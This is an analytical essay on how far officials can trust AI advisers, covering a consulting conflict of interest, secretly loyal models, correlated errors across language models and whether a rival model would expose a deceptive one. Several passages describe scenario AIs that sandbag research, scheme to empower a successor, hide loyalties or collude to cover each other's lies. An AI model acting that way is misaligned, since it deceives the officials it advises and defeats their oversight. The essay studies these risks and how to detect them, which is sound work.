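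Most federal agencies share the Justice Department's lawyers in court, which is reasonable because nearly all of them answer to the President. The department used to represent the Senate too, but in 1978 Congress created the office of Senate Legal Counsel, which gave the Senate its own lawyers for disputes with the executive. A senator who relied on the executive's AI adviser would still have separate lawyers in court, but most of the advice she received would no longer be independent of the executive.

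### McKinsey's work for a regulator and the companies it regulated

Consulting firms face looser rules than law firms. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which approves medicines for sale, paid the consulting firm McKinsey more than $140 million between 2008 and 2022. From 2004 to 2019, McKinsey also worked on at least 75 projects for Purdue Pharma and its affiliates. Purdue made the opioid painkiller OxyContin.

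*The Firm and the FDA* (2022), an interim report by the House Oversight Committee's Democratic staff, found that at least 22 McKinsey consultants had worked for both the FDA and opioid makers on related topics, some at the same time. The staff counted 37 FDA contracts with at least one consultant who was working, or had previously worked, for Purdue. McKinsey had supplied staffing lists for only 37 of its 76 FDA contracts, so if both figures are right, every contract the committee could check had such an overlap.

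In 2011, at least four consultants on a $1.8 million FDA contract to improve drug safety were also working for Purdue. One Purdue project involved writing scripts for the company's meeting with the FDA about the safety of OxyContin for children. In 2017, a McKinsey partner began helping to modernise the FDA's Office of New Drugs while advising Purdue on a drug that the company would soon submit to that office.

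Information also passed between the two sides of the firm. In 2016 a partner encouraged colleagues to tell Purdue about McKinsey's work on Sentinel, the FDA's system for monitoring the safety of drugs already on sale. In 2018 consultants who had worked for Purdue contributed to the firm's memo for the incoming health secretary, Alex Azar, and one wanted it to emphasise the "important societal benefit" of opioids. That year, consultants also noted that a colleague's claim about opioids had got into a speech by the head of the FDA, although the colleague had "made it up entirely". People who heard the speech would have assumed the claim came from the FDA.

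Many of McKinsey's FDA contracts required it to disclose possible conflicts of interest. The House Oversight Committee found no evidence that McKinsey had disclosed its work for opioid makers, and said the firm appeared to have repeatedly certified that it had no conflicts. In the committee's *Committee Releases Report Uncovering Significant Conflicts of Interest at McKinsey & Co* (2022), the chairwoman, Carolyn Maloney, complained that the FDA had relied on McKinsey for advice on drug safety while opioid makers were paying the firm to help them avoid tougher regulation.

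McKinsey replied the same day in its *Statement on report by the US House Committee on Oversight and Reform* (2022) that its work for the FDA concerned administration and operations, and that it had never advised the agency on regulatory decisions or specific drugs. The firm said it turned down work if it could not deal with a conflict appropriately. It called its work for opioid makers lawful but conceded that it had fallen short of the firm's standards, and said that in 2019 it had stopped advising clients on opioid business. Republicans on the committee objected to its priorities more than to its findings. They said Congress should concentrate instead on drugs crossing the southern border, KIRO 7 (2022) reported.

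McKinsey's answer is compatible with most of what the committee found. A consultant who reorganises a drug-safety office learns who makes its decisions and what worries them, even without recommending that it approve a drug. Purdue had good reason to want that knowledge, and in 2014 a McKinsey partner told its chief executive that the firm offered an unequalled capability "based on who we know and what we know". However, the committee's summary does not identify any drug decision that the FDA changed because of McKinsey's advice. In December 2024 McKinsey agreed to pay $650 million to resolve criminal and civil cases over its work for Purdue, including an allegation that it had not told the FDA about the conflict of interest.

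Two FDA managers who compared notes about McKinsey would probably not have discovered its conflict of interest in advising both the FDA and Purdue. Both would have met capable consultants who gave sensible advice about organisation charts. They would have had to compare notes with Purdue to find the conflict. Investigators eventually found it by reading emails, which the consultants had to send because they were separate people who didn't share a memory. An AI collective with a common memory might leave no such messages, although its conversations with clients could still be on record if someone had insisted on keeping them.

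### When the hidden aim belongs to a person

An AI adviser could also work for someone its users don't know about. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar analyse this danger in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report from the research organisation Forethought. They observe that seizing power illegally has always required help from many people, such as soldiers and civil servants, who might refuse. AI systems that did those people's jobs could remove this obstacle. Besides systems with secret loyalties, the report considers systems that are openly loyal to a leader and powerful systems that only a few people can use.

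A chief executive, perhaps with one or two engineers, could give a model a secret loyalty to him by training it to behave lawfully until it had an opportunity to help him. If the company used this model to build the next one, it could pass on the loyalty, which might eventually reach the systems that run a country's weapons. The shared aim in this case is the executive's, and the AI has no plans of its own, but the officials it advises could hardly distinguish this from a case where it did.

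*AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* (2026) defines a secretly loyal model as one that advances a particular actor's interests without its operators, auditors or users being told. According to the paper, people can already train such loyalties into open-weight models, which anyone can download, in a form that escapes black-box audits, where the auditor sees only the model's inputs and outputs. Officials who compare the advice they have received are conducting a small audit of this kind, usually with fewer questions and less skill than a professional, so they cannot count on finding a well-hidden loyalty.

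The paper also mentions a leading model that consulted one individual's views before answering some politically sensitive questions. The description fits Grok 4, from Elon Musk's company xAI. In July 2025 users noticed from Grok's displayed searches that it was looking for Musk's opinions on subjects such as the Israeli–Palestinian conflict. xAI said the model had reasoned that it had no opinions of its own, so it had looked for the company's or Musk's. The company then changed the model's instructions. If xAI's explanation is right, a model can come to favour its owner's views without anyone planning it.

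An AI's loyalty to a person is in some ways easier to investigate than an aim of its own. If somebody installed the loyalty, they may confess or leave records, and investigators can ask who gained from the advice. But that person can also obstruct the investigation, for instance by choosing the auditors. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar therefore recommend independent audits, security that prevents insiders from tampering with a model, and access to the most powerful systems for several parties. The AI Futures Project adds that a company able to read a model's reasoning well enough to detect misaligned plans can also find hidden loyalties.

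### Whether copies want the same thing

A collective like Agent-5 is dangerous largely because its copies share an aim. The simplest reason to expect a shared aim is that copies of one trained network should have the same tendencies. Keeping the copies separate may also be harder than it looks. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reported in August 2026 that supposedly isolated AI agents had communicated with one another. This is stronger evidence that isolation can fail than that agents share aims, since agents can exchange messages without wanting the same outcome.

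Two copies of a system can have the same kind of aim and still want different things. If training produces a system that wants its user's approval, the senator's copy wants to please the senator and the general's copy wants to please the general. When the two officials disagree, their copies have opposing interests. Agent-5 is different because every copy has the single goal of making the world safe for Agent-4, whichever official it advises. A large part of the question is which kind of aim training produces.

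Current models take instructions from whoever is using them, so a developer can run two copies of one model on opposite sides of a negotiation. Copies with the same training can therefore work against each other on a task, but they may still share an aim. Both negotiators might bargain hard over the price and still favour a contract that keeps AI systems in charge of enforcing it, if training had given them that preference.

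Copies may also diverge. In their notes to AI 2027, Kokotajlo and Lifland suppose that the Agent-4 collective experiences about ten years of history in two months, as new ideas spread and change. For Agent-5 they estimate about a century in half a year, long enough for institutions to rise and fall and for new ideologies to form. This is in tension with their claim that the Agent-4 collective has much less factional conflict than any human organisation. A common memory could limit divergence by spreading each new idea to every copy, but human societies with shared newspapers and libraries still have factions.

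Gatlen, who wrote a long response to AI 2027, expects tension between successive models. He thinks Agent-4 would hesitate to build Agent-5 because it could not be sure its successor would share its goals, and that it might work slowly to avoid being replaced. He puts the chance that Agent-4 could align Agent-5 well enough within a month at 7.4%, and the chance that it would believe it had done so at 21.3%. He also doubts that AIs from different developers could make and enforce a bargain. He says his probabilities come from intuition, so their decimal places mean little, but the problem he describes is real, because a misaligned AI that builds a successor faces the same difficulty OpenBrain faced when it built Agent-4.

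His argument applies less strongly to identical copies, which have no new training to make them differ. But the copies might not stay identical for long. If the general's copy kept a private memory and the developer retrained it every month on his work alone, it could come to differ from the senator's copy almost as much as a new model would. The government would then get some variety in its advice and some protection against coordination, but it would have many more systems to test. It might prefer a single one that auditors could examine thoroughly.

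### When the adviser is trustworthy

In the slowdown ending, OpenBrain builds a trustworthy adviser in stages. Safer-1 is misaligned, but it reasons in English, so people can read its plans and would notice a plot. Researchers study how different kinds of training affect the models' thoughts and find a method that gives Safer-2 the intended goals. Safer-2 can follow Safer-3's reasoning, which humans cannot. Safer-3 then designs Safer-4, which is far more intelligent than any human. People's trust in Safer-4 therefore depends on earlier models' assessments of their successors. That trust is justified in the story, and none of the models from Safer-2 onward slants its advice for its own purposes.

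Even an honest adviser can give every official the same wrong advice, and Safer-3 is uncertain whether humans might lose control of its successors. Its users can also reject good advice. Safer-3 offers the President several strategies, including a deal with China that would leave more time for caution, but he chooses to race after consulting his advisers and the Oversight Committee.

Someone also has to give a trustworthy AI its orders. In Kokotajlo and Lifland's notes, project leaders' orders override those from other people on the project, and orders formally approved by the Oversight Committee override those from individual leaders. The committee has five to ten technology executives and five to ten government officials, including the President. The senator in the earlier example would probably not be on it.

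The committee's members can read one another's conversations with the models, so none of them can try out a doubtful idea in private. A law firm could hardly resolve a conflict between its clients by giving them the same kind of access to each other's files. The arrangement also doesn't help people outside the committee, who can't read the records.

In May 2028 the public gets a smaller version of Safer-4 that has secret instructions to improve people's feelings about AI. This version may be perfectly obedient, but it seems to meet the definition of a secretly loyal AI, because it promotes the interests of the people who control it without its users' knowledge. If the senator, the secretary and the general all asked it whether to give AI more authority, it might well encourage all three, and their agreement would then be misleading.

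The committee is more careful about the 2028 election. Few of its members support the opposition candidate, but it gives both major parties equal access to the AI, partly on principle and partly because somebody might tell the press if it didn't. If the President gets advice on handling a crisis, his opponent can get the same advice and try to stop him from taking credit for the ideas. Equal access is fair to the candidates, but voters also rely on each campaign to find the other's mistakes, and two campaigns with the same adviser may miss the same ones.

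AI Futures Project's scenario leaves open whether the committee eventually gives up its power or uses the AI to keep it. People could normally use cheap, powerful AI to investigate who runs their country. But the committee could allow them only systems that hid the extent of the committee's power, which Kokotajlo and Lifland would count as subverting democracy. A citizen would need an adviser that the committee did not control to find out whether this had happened.

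The scenario does not recommend this ending. *AI 2040: Plan A*, a later plan by the same team, has the United States and China agree to delay superintelligence until 2040. Rodriguez and Cox describe a cautious decade spent on solving alignment, spreading the technology's power widely and keeping the process reversible. According to Axios, several companies in several countries would develop AI slowly under the plan, which lists concentrated power among the dangers that a slower pace could reduce. Officials could then consult systems from more than one developer, which would make it harder for a single company or committee to control all their advice.

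## Whether models from different developers make the same mistakes

Consulting several developers' models would do little good if the models were all wrong about the same things. Software engineers faced a similar problem in the 1980s, when some proposed protecting aircraft and nuclear reactors from programming mistakes by having separate teams each write their own version of the same program. A computer would run all the versions and follow the majority. The calculations in favour of this idea were based on the assumption that teams who never spoke to each other would make unrelated mistakes.

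### Twenty-seven programs for one job

*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested the assumption that separately written programs fail independently. Knight and Leveson gave 27 students at two American universities the same specification for a small anti-missile program, which had to decide from radar readings whether to launch an interceptor, and told them not to discuss the work. Each program had to pass 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on the same million test cases.

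Of the 27 programs, 23 were right more than 99.9% of the time, including six that never failed. If their failures had been independent, two or more programs would have failed on the same case about 126 times. This happened 1,255 times, and in two cases eight programs failed together.

Some of the shared mistakes are easy to understand in hindsight. One task was to determine whether three points lie on a straight line. If they do, the angle they form is either zero or 180 degrees, depending on which point is in the middle, and more than one student handled only one of these cases. Four students assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles is the same as comparing the angles, but this gives wrong answers in borderline cases because computers round numbers. Students at different universities made the same mistakes, and so did the programmer with the most professional experience of such systems.

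In a follow-up study, Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990) concluded that minor differences in how the teams worked would do little to prevent shared failures.

### Why separate programs fail together

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, had already shown that programs can fail together simply because some inputs are harder than others. For each input, let θ be the proportion of all possible programmers whose program would fail on it. Two programs chosen at random will both fail on that input with probability θ². Over all inputs,

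P(both fail) = mean of θ² = (mean of θ)² + variance of θ

If the programs were independent, there would be only the first term, (mean of θ)². That requires the variance to be zero, which means that every input is equally hard.

Two programs can fail together much more often if they find the same questions hard. Suppose each program fails on 1% of easy questions, which make up 90% of the total, and on 60% of hard questions, which make up the other 10%. Each then fails on 6.9% of all questions. If their failures were independent across all questions, both would fail on 0.48% of them. If their failures are independent only within the easy group and within the hard group, both fail on 3.6%, and almost all of these are hard questions (10% × 60% × 60%). When one program is wrong, the other is also wrong 52% of the time.

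Taking a majority vote among such programs hardly reduces errors. The majority of three programs is wrong on 6.5% of questions, compared with 1.4% if their errors were independent. The majority of seven is wrong on 7.1%, which is worse than a single program, because most programs get the hard questions wrong and a larger group is more likely to have a wrong majority on them.

Officials tend to ask for second opinions on hard questions, so they may see a higher error rate than average. In this example, a second program is right 93.1% of the time overall but only 40% on hard questions.

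### Exams with an answer key

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 AI models. On Stanford's Helm leaderboard, 71 models answered 14,042 multiple-choice questions, each with three wrong answers. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with a third of the time if they had chosen wrong answers at random. On a leaderboard run by Hugging Face, 349 models answered 12,032 questions, most of which had ten options. There the models chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random choices.

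On Helm, two models from the same company agreed on wrong answers only 2.2 percentage points more often than other pairs. Accuracy had a larger effect, and two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average agreed about 13.5 points more often. On the Hugging Face leaderboard the two effects were closer, at 6.6 points for a shared company and about 5 for accuracy. A government that buys the best model from each of two developers may therefore be choosing a pair that is especially likely to share mistakes.

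Models from different developers can also be less independent than they appear. On Helm, a Google model and one from Writer, a smaller company, gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong. Kim and colleagues knew of no public statement that the two models were related. An official who consulted both would in effect not have received an independent second opinion.

Shared mistakes also make models poor judges of one another. A model that marks another's answers will tend to accept a wrong answer that it would have given itself, so an official who asks one model to check another's advice may miss mistakes that both make. Kim and colleagues found that each judge overrated models less accurate than itself, particularly those from its own company. In *Great Models Think Alike and This Undermines AI Oversight* (2025), Goel and colleagues examined the tendency of AI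 judges to favour models similar to themselves. They used a different measure of similarity, which accounts for the probability each model assigns to each answer, and also found that more capable models make more similar mistakes.

*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) tested models as judges choosing the better of two answers. Among leading models from different developers, the average correlation between errors was 0.42, about the same as the 0.40 among Google's Gemini models. Between a leading model and an open-weight one, it was only 0.07. The open-weight judges were less accurate on this test, so including them in a panel added more independent evidence but did not always make the majority more accurate.

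Larger panels of models also provide fewer independent opinions than their size suggests. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), nine AI judges provided as much information as about 2.2 independent ones. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas nine independent judges would all be wrong on fewer than one item on average. *Detecting Cryptographically Relevant Software Packages with Collaborative LLMs* (2026) used five models to classify software and estimated that they were worth about 1.6 independent evaluations.

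Models all fail on the same problem more often than correlations between pairs of them would suggest. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026), Josef Chen tested 67 models from 21 developers, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on competition mathematics problems. All 67 failed on 17 of 330 problems, or 5.2%, while a standard statistical model based on the pairwise correlations predicted 2.1%. Seventeen is a small number, and the answer key could have been wrong for a few of those problems, in which case correct answers would have been marked as mistakes.

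But mistakes in the answer key probably don't explain most of the shared error. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) asked small models to estimate quantities and then audited the reference answers. The audit flagged 5.5% of items, but removing them changed the models' average error per item by only about 5%. Errors correlated at 0.59 between different models, compared with 0.91 for the same model asked twice. By the formula for the effective number of advisers, 30 different models were worth 1.65 independent ones.

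### Questions without an answer key

Officials rarely ask multiple-choice questions, but researchers have also compared models' answers to open-ended questions, which are harder to mark. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), by Jiang and colleagues, found that different models' answers were often very similar in meaning. Kim and colleagues cite a study by Wenger and Kenett that found AI models' answers on creative tasks resemble one another much more than people's do.

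But advisers can sound alike without making the same mistakes. Two civil servants may write in the same departmental style and still disagree about the budget. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, tested whether models that give similar answers also make similar errors. They collected 50 answers from each of 38 models to each of 100 open-ended prompts of the kind used in *Artificial Hivemind*. They then used two measures of how much each pair of models differed.

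The first measure compared the meaning of the answers. The second used file compression, since two texts that share many patterns can be compressed into less space together than separately. Tieman and Markou repeated the compression with the characters shuffled to subtract the part of the result that reflected only how often each character appeared.

They then tested the models on ten benchmarks and counted how often each pair gave the same wrong answer. They adjusted the result so that 0 meant no more shared failure than chance and 1 meant as much as possible. Shared failure was 0.167 for the pairs that differed least on the compression measure and 0.086 for those that differed most. It barely changed with difference in meaning, at 0.141 for the most similar pairs and 0.139 for the least similar. An official who chose two chatbots because their answers read differently could therefore be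 choosing on the wrong basis.

Even the most different pairs of models failed together more often than chance would predict. The adjustment for chance accounted for wrong answers that many models tend to give, but did not fully account for some questions being harder than others, so some of the remaining excess may be the effect that Eckhardt and Lee described. The compression measure is also a weak predictor of shared failure, with an average rank correlation of −0.22 after Tieman and Markou controlled for ability and meaning. They have not yet tested whether a group of models chosen with this measure would be more accurate.

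Some leading models differ noticeably when they assess policy documents. For *When Federal Agencies Pick AI Vendors, They Are Buying Different Policy Interpretations* (2026), Carvão, Adler and colleagues asked several commercial models to assess AI policies using the same checklist. The models split their emphasis among five subjects, including national security and civil rights. The researchers used 91 model policies, then checked the results against 883 more documents.

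ChatGPT and Claude identified the cybersecurity and audit requirements in the Biden administration's rule on which countries could obtain the most powerful American AI systems, while Grok treated the rule mainly as an export control. Across all the documents, Grok assigned more than 70% of its weight to one subject per bill. ChatGPT and Claude were more than twice as likely as Grok to identify a policy as having several aims.

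These results are some of the best evidence that a second developer's model can add something to policy advice. An official who had asked only Grok about the rule might not have learned about the audits. But ChatGPT's and Claude's answers covered much the same provisions, so an official would have gained less from consulting those two. The study measured what the models emphasised, and two models can emphasise different parts of a policy while making the same wrong prediction about its effects.

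### Forecasts and bad luck

Much policy advice depends on forecasts. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro for the probability of a "yes" on 568 settled questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. The correlations between the models' errors ranged from 0.74 to 0.82, with an average of 0.77. With errors this correlated, three models are equivalent to about 1.2 independent ones.

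That description goes too far, because forecasters scored on the same outcomes share some of their error even when their judgment is perfect. Suppose an event has a 30% chance of happening and two forecasters correctly say 30%. If it happens, both are 70 points too low, and if it doesn't, both are 30 points too high. Over many such events, their errors have a correlation of 1. If each forecaster also makes independent mistakes, typically of 20 points, the correlation is still 0.84, which is higher than for any pair of Spiro's models.

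A fair comparison therefore needs human forecasters who answered the same questions. Spiro says correlations between human forecasters' errors are usually between 0.1 and 0.3, but this range comes from an earlier study, not from these 568 questions.

Spiro's results give a rough estimate of how much of the models' error was luck. The Brier score is the average squared difference between a forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 for yes and 0 for no. The Metaculus crowd scored 0.084 and the models scored between 0.161 and 0.183. Luck affected the crowd too, so it should account for no more than 0.084, or about half of the models' error. The correlation between the models' mistakes of judgment would then be between about 0.5 and 0.77. This calculation assumes the models had not learned the outcomes during training. Spiro flagged 27% of the questions as ones whose outcomes the models had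 probably learned, but leaving these out barely changed the correlation.

Shared errors would matter more if people adopted them, so Spiro looked at 179 questions that were open both before and after ChatGPT launched in November 2022. The Metaculus crowd's forecasts moved towards the models' answers, but also towards the truth. After allowing for this, Spiro found no clear influence from the models. The test had only about a 23% chance of detecting an effect as small as the one it estimated, so it can't rule out some influence. Metaculus forecasters were also much more accurate than these models and had little reason to copy them, whereas a minister with little time to prepare for a meeting might have more reason to do so.

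Models with correlated errors can still be worth combining. *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd* (2026) tested five leading models and a specially trained version of an open model on questions from a 2025 forecasting tournament. When limited to five forecasts per question, the best combination used four models, including Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5 and Grok 4. Grok 4 was only the third most accurate, but it was the hardest to replace because its errors were less like the others'.

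Correlations also vary with the task. In Spiro's forecasts, the errors of Claude and Gemini had a correlation of 0.74. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) scored models on 62 tasks and found a correlation of only 0.12 between Claude's and Gemini's deviations, while the correlations among eight other models averaged 0.90. The two studies used different versions of the models and different scores. Even so, an official should be wary of assuming that two models that make different mistakes on one kind of question will do so on another.

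### Whether hard questions explain the pattern

Kim and colleagues compared the models with random guessing, which ignores differences in difficulty between questions. Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, reanalysed data from the same two leaderboards to see how much this mattered. (Garg also co-wrote the 2025 paper.) They first assumed that a model's chance of answering correctly depended only on its ability, and found that models agreed much more than this predicted. When they also let the questions differ in difficulty, the excess agreement shrank substantially, and some pairs agreed slightly less than predicted.

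The difficulty of the questions may therefore explain much of what looked like a monoculture. But Jo and colleagues had to infer which questions were hard from the models' own answers, and this can hide a real monoculture. When they analysed OpenAI's models alone, the models hardly seemed correlated, because the analysis treated any question they all got wrong as hard. The correlation became visible after they added other companies' models, some of which answered those questions correctly.

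Jo and colleagues conclude that the Helm data cannot show whether the models are independent or all similar. The Hugging Face data included a wider range of models, which formed two groups that seemed to reflect who had developed them. Jo and colleagues take this as evidence that some of the similarity is real.

If two models give an official the same wrong answer, knowing why can help her decide what to do next. She should ask a person if the question is hard only for AI models. If it is hard for everybody, a human expert may well get it wrong too, and she would do better to choose a policy that she can reverse.

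### Suspected causes

One suspected cause of shared mistakes is overlapping training text, which could carry the same false claim into every model. Another is training on other models' output, which could pass on their mistakes. Developers also use similar kinds of post-training, the stage that turns a text-predicting network into a helpful assistant, often by rewarding answers that people rate highly. Most of the models share a basic design, the transformer.

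Researchers have tested these explanations only partly. Spiro suggested overlapping data, similar post-training and similar design as causes but did not try to separate them. Kim and colleagues found that on the Hugging Face leaderboard, models with the same base architecture agreed on wrong answers 7.6 points more often. Models that share an architecture often have other things in common, so the architecture may not be the cause. In contrast, *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* found no clear difference between pairs of models from the same family and other pairs.

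The evidence about post-training is more direct, though it mainly concerns variety within a single model. In *Generative Monoculture in Large Language Models*, Wu, Black and Chandrasekaran (2024) compared book reviews by AI models with reviews by readers on Goodreads. Readers disagreed about many of the books, but the chat version of Llama 2 gave overwhelmingly positive reviews. Making the model's word choice more random, or asking it to write as a particular person, did not solve the problem. They think post-training is the likely cause. They found similar narrowing in models from different developers, so an official who asked two of them to review her plan might get two favourable reviews that told her little about how good the plan was.

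Models may also have learned mistakes that people were already making. Before ChatGPT's release, Metaculus forecasters tended to overestimate the chance of a "yes" on the same subjects as Spiro's models did, with a correlation of 0.87. This is weak evidence because the comparison used only five subjects. If the pattern holds, a model may share some of an official's errors as well as those of other models.

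Training on another model's output is the least tested of these explanations. Outsiders can rarely tell whether a developer has done this, as the similarity between the Google and Writer models illustrates. Researchers could train small models on separate collections of text, train some also on another model's answers, and compare their mistakes. The results might not carry over to much larger models, but they would separate the possible causes.

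The cause of shared mistakes matters to a government that wants more independent advice. If the cause is overlapping training data, the government could commission a model trained on different material, such as its own archives. This may not help much if the models make the same mistakes because the questions are hard.

### How much a second developer's model adds

The correlations from these studies allow a rough estimate of how much a second model adds. The last column of the table shows how many independent advisers two equally accurate models would be equivalent to.

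| Task | Correlation of errors | Two models are worth |
|---|---|---|
| Estimating quantities, same small model asked twice | 0.91 | 1.05 |
| Estimating quantities, different small models | 0.59 | 1.26 |
| Choosing the better of two answers, leading models from different developers | 0.42 | 1.41 |
| Mixed exam questions, different developers | 0.46 | 1.37 |
| Harder exam questions, different developers | 0.38 | 1.45 |
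| Forecasting, different developers | 0.77 | 1.13 |

The exam figures come from 15 of the models that Chen tested. If correlations like those between different models applied to estimates of a quantity, averaging two models' estimates would reduce an official's typical error by 6% to 17%, compared with 29% for two independent advisers.

When two models disagree on a yes-or-no question, there is no majority answer, but the disagreement can still alert the official to a possible mistake. Suppose each model is wrong 10% of the time and their errors have a correlation of 0.46, Chen's average for models from different developers on the mixed questions. The second model would then disagree with about 49% of the first one's mistakes. With a correlation of 0.53, Chen's average for models from the same developer, it would disagree with about 42%. An independent adviser with the same error rate would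 disagree with 90%.

When the two models agree, the official can be about 94% confident instead of 90%, whether the models come from the same developer or different ones. If an independent adviser agreed with the first model, she could be almost 99% confident. In this example, a second model is worth having, but she would get most of the benefit even if it came from the same developer as the first.

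A weaker second model might catch more mistakes. If it were wrong 20% of the time, and its errors had a correlation of only 0.07 with the first model's, as *Agreement Overstates Evidence* found between leading and open-weight judges, it would disagree with about 72% of the first model's mistakes. But the two models would disagree on 24% of all questions instead of about 10%, and somebody would have to look into each disagreement. That extra work may be reasonable for a decision about war, but probably not for ordinary correspondence.

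Somebody also has to work out which model is right. On Chen's harder questions, the best single model answered 85% correctly, and at least one of the 15 models was right on 97%. Always choosing a model with the right answer would have gained 12 points. Chen tested four automatic ways of choosing a model on an easier set of questions, where perfect choices would have gained about 4 points. The four methods achieved almost none of that gain. One of them, a smaller model that was given each question and a description of every model's strengths, chose the best overall model every time.

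Real policy advice could be better or worse than these figures suggest. An official can give her advisers different documents and ask them to explain their reasons, which most of these tests did not allow. But her questions also lack multiple-choice options, which may make shared failure more likely. When Chen removed the options from a set of graduate-level science questions, all the models in the test failed together on 12.7% of them. (AI judges marked these answers, so they may have added some shared errors of their own.)

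Benchmarks also use questions with known answers, and developers can train their models to get such questions right. Whether a tariff is worth its cost may have no known answer, because it depends partly on what the government values and nobody may ever find out what would have happened without the tariff. A government could still test some of the advice it receives by asking several models to predict next year's tax receipts or the number of applicants for a new benefit, then counting how often they were wrong on the same questions. After a few years it would know something about the errors models share on its own questions, although by then it would probably be using newer models.

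## Whether a rival adviser would expose a deceptive one

Models from different developers can share honest mistakes, but an official may worry more that her adviser is lying to her. A natural remedy is to consult a rival company's model as well, in the hope that it will expose the lie. This works only if four premises hold:

1. The rival can detect the deception.
2. The rival has a reason to report it.
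3. The official can tell which adviser is right.
4. The official consults the rival in time.

If each premise holds 80% of the time when the ones above it hold, the rival will expose a given lie only 41% of the time. Even that might discourage lying, since an adviser that told ten lies would get away with all of them only about one time in 200. But this assumes the rival's chance of exposing each lie is independent of what happens with the others. If the two AIs had agreed to cover for each other, the rival would keep quiet about all ten.

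### Detecting the deception

A rival adviser can catch a cleverer one because finding a fault in a plan is often easier than making the plan. A model that could not have designed an amphibious landing might still look up the harbour's depth and find that it is too shallow for the ships.

The AI Futures Project gives an example of this in AI 2027. Agent-3 adds small random disturbances, or "noise", to copies of Agent-4 and finds that they get better at some AI safety research. Noise should make a system worse, so the improvement suggests that Agent-4 had been using part of its intelligence to do the work badly. Other tools that look for patterns of activity associated with deception also raise alarms, although they are prone to false ones. Even after the committee votes to keep using Agent-4, the weaker AIs can read most of its research, understand some of it and flag some of its lies.

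But Agent-3 works inside OpenBrain and can experiment on Agent-4 directly. A rival company's model would normally see only the advice the official showed it, and an audit of that advice alone can miss a well-hidden loyalty. The rival might also overlook a false claim because it would have made the same mistake.

Whether a rival could expose deception also depends on how far behind it is, and a gap of a few months can be large once AI systems do most AI research. In the scenario, OpenBrain is making a year's worth of progress in its methods every week by September 2027. If that pace lasted two months, a rival two months behind would lack eight or nine years of progress at the old rate. It might then be unable to follow the reasoning behind a plan, let alone find the flaw in it.

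DeepCent-2 detects Agent-5's deception without access to Agent-5's network, by recognising that Agent-5 is doing what DeepCent-2 would do if it had the chance. But this method works best for a rival with similar intentions, which has less reason to tell anybody.

### When two biased advisers are better than one

Economists have studied when a biased expert has a reason to correct another. In Vijay Krishna and John Morgan's *A model of expertise* (2001), a decision-maker consults two experts in turn. Both know the facts she lacks, the second hears what the first told her, and each wants her decision to be somewhat higher or lower than is best for her.

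Suppose a general knows how many missiles the country needs but always wants 20 more. The official can't just subtract 20 from his figure, because the general would expect this and add 40. So she also consults a budget director, who knows the right number too but always wants 20 fewer. She buys what the general asks for unless the director proposes a cut of more than 40, in which case she follows the director.

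If the country needs 100 missiles and the general asks for 130, the director can propose 80, the number he wants. The general wanted 120, so he ends up 40 short, whereas the truth would have left him only 20 short. If the general asks for 100, the director will not propose a cut, because cutting more than 40 would leave fewer than 60 missiles, which he likes less than 100. The general therefore does best by telling the truth. The official can believe a proposal for a very large cut because the director would make one only if the general had exaggerated.

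If a second general who also wants 20 more took the director's place, he would have no reason to object to the first general's exaggeration, and the official would find two generals as hard to believe as one.

Krishna and Morgan prove that consulting both experts never helps when they are biased in the same direction and always helps when they are biased in opposite directions. Even opposed experts cannot reveal everything if each speaks only once. In the missile example, the official's rule fails if the country needs only 10 missiles, because the general can ask for 30 and the director cannot propose a cut of more than 40. Krishna and Morgan find that the experts may reveal everything in an extended debate where they can rebut each other.

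Two misaligned AIs could resemble either pair, depending on the question. If each wants as much power as it can get, each has a good reason to point out the other's faults when the official asks which of them should manage the power grid. But if she asks whether engineers should keep the right to overrule the system, both would prefer that she decide against it. Rival AIs would then be a good check on each other when she is choosing between them, but a poor one when she is deciding whether to trust any AI with the job.

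The official in the example also knows which way each adviser leans and by how much. She might not know this about an AI whose developer had failed to give it the intended aims. She could assume two systems were opponents because they disagreed about contracts, and then be reassured when they agreed about engineers.

### A market of misaligned advisers

More advisers might solve this problem if their biases differed enough. Collina, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Alignment via Competition*, show how a person could get good advice from several AIs even if none of them wanted what she wanted. Their condition is that some weighted average of the AIs' utilities, which are numbers for how much each likes an outcome, comes close to the user's own:

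|w₁U₁(a, y) + … + wₖUₖ(a, y) + c − u(a, y)| ≤ ε

Here a is the user's action and y is the state of the world, such as which disease a patient has. Each U is one AI's utility, and u is the user's. The weights w are nonnegative and add up to 1, and c is any constant. The error, ε, is the largest remaining difference over all actions and states.

Collina and colleagues give the example of a doctor whose AI advisers each favour one drug company. Suppose three models score three drugs from 0 to 100 as the doctor would, except that each adds 30 points to its sponsor's drug. No single model is reliable, but averaging their scores adds 10 points to every drug, which leaves the order unchanged. The condition therefore holds with no error.

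Under this condition, if the doctor tries the models and then relies on the one that serves her best, her utility in equilibrium is at most 2ε below what she would get from a perfectly aligned model. (In equilibrium, no owner can gain by changing its model alone.) To see why, suppose ε is zero and she is doing worse than she would with a perfectly aligned model. Any owner could win her over by making its model give perfectly aligned advice. If no owner would gain by doing so, each must like the present outcome at least as much as the better one. Any weighted average of their utilities would then be at least as high for the present outcome. But one such average matches the doctor's utility, which is higher for the better outcome. At least one owner would therefore gain by switching, so the present outcome can't be an equilibrium.

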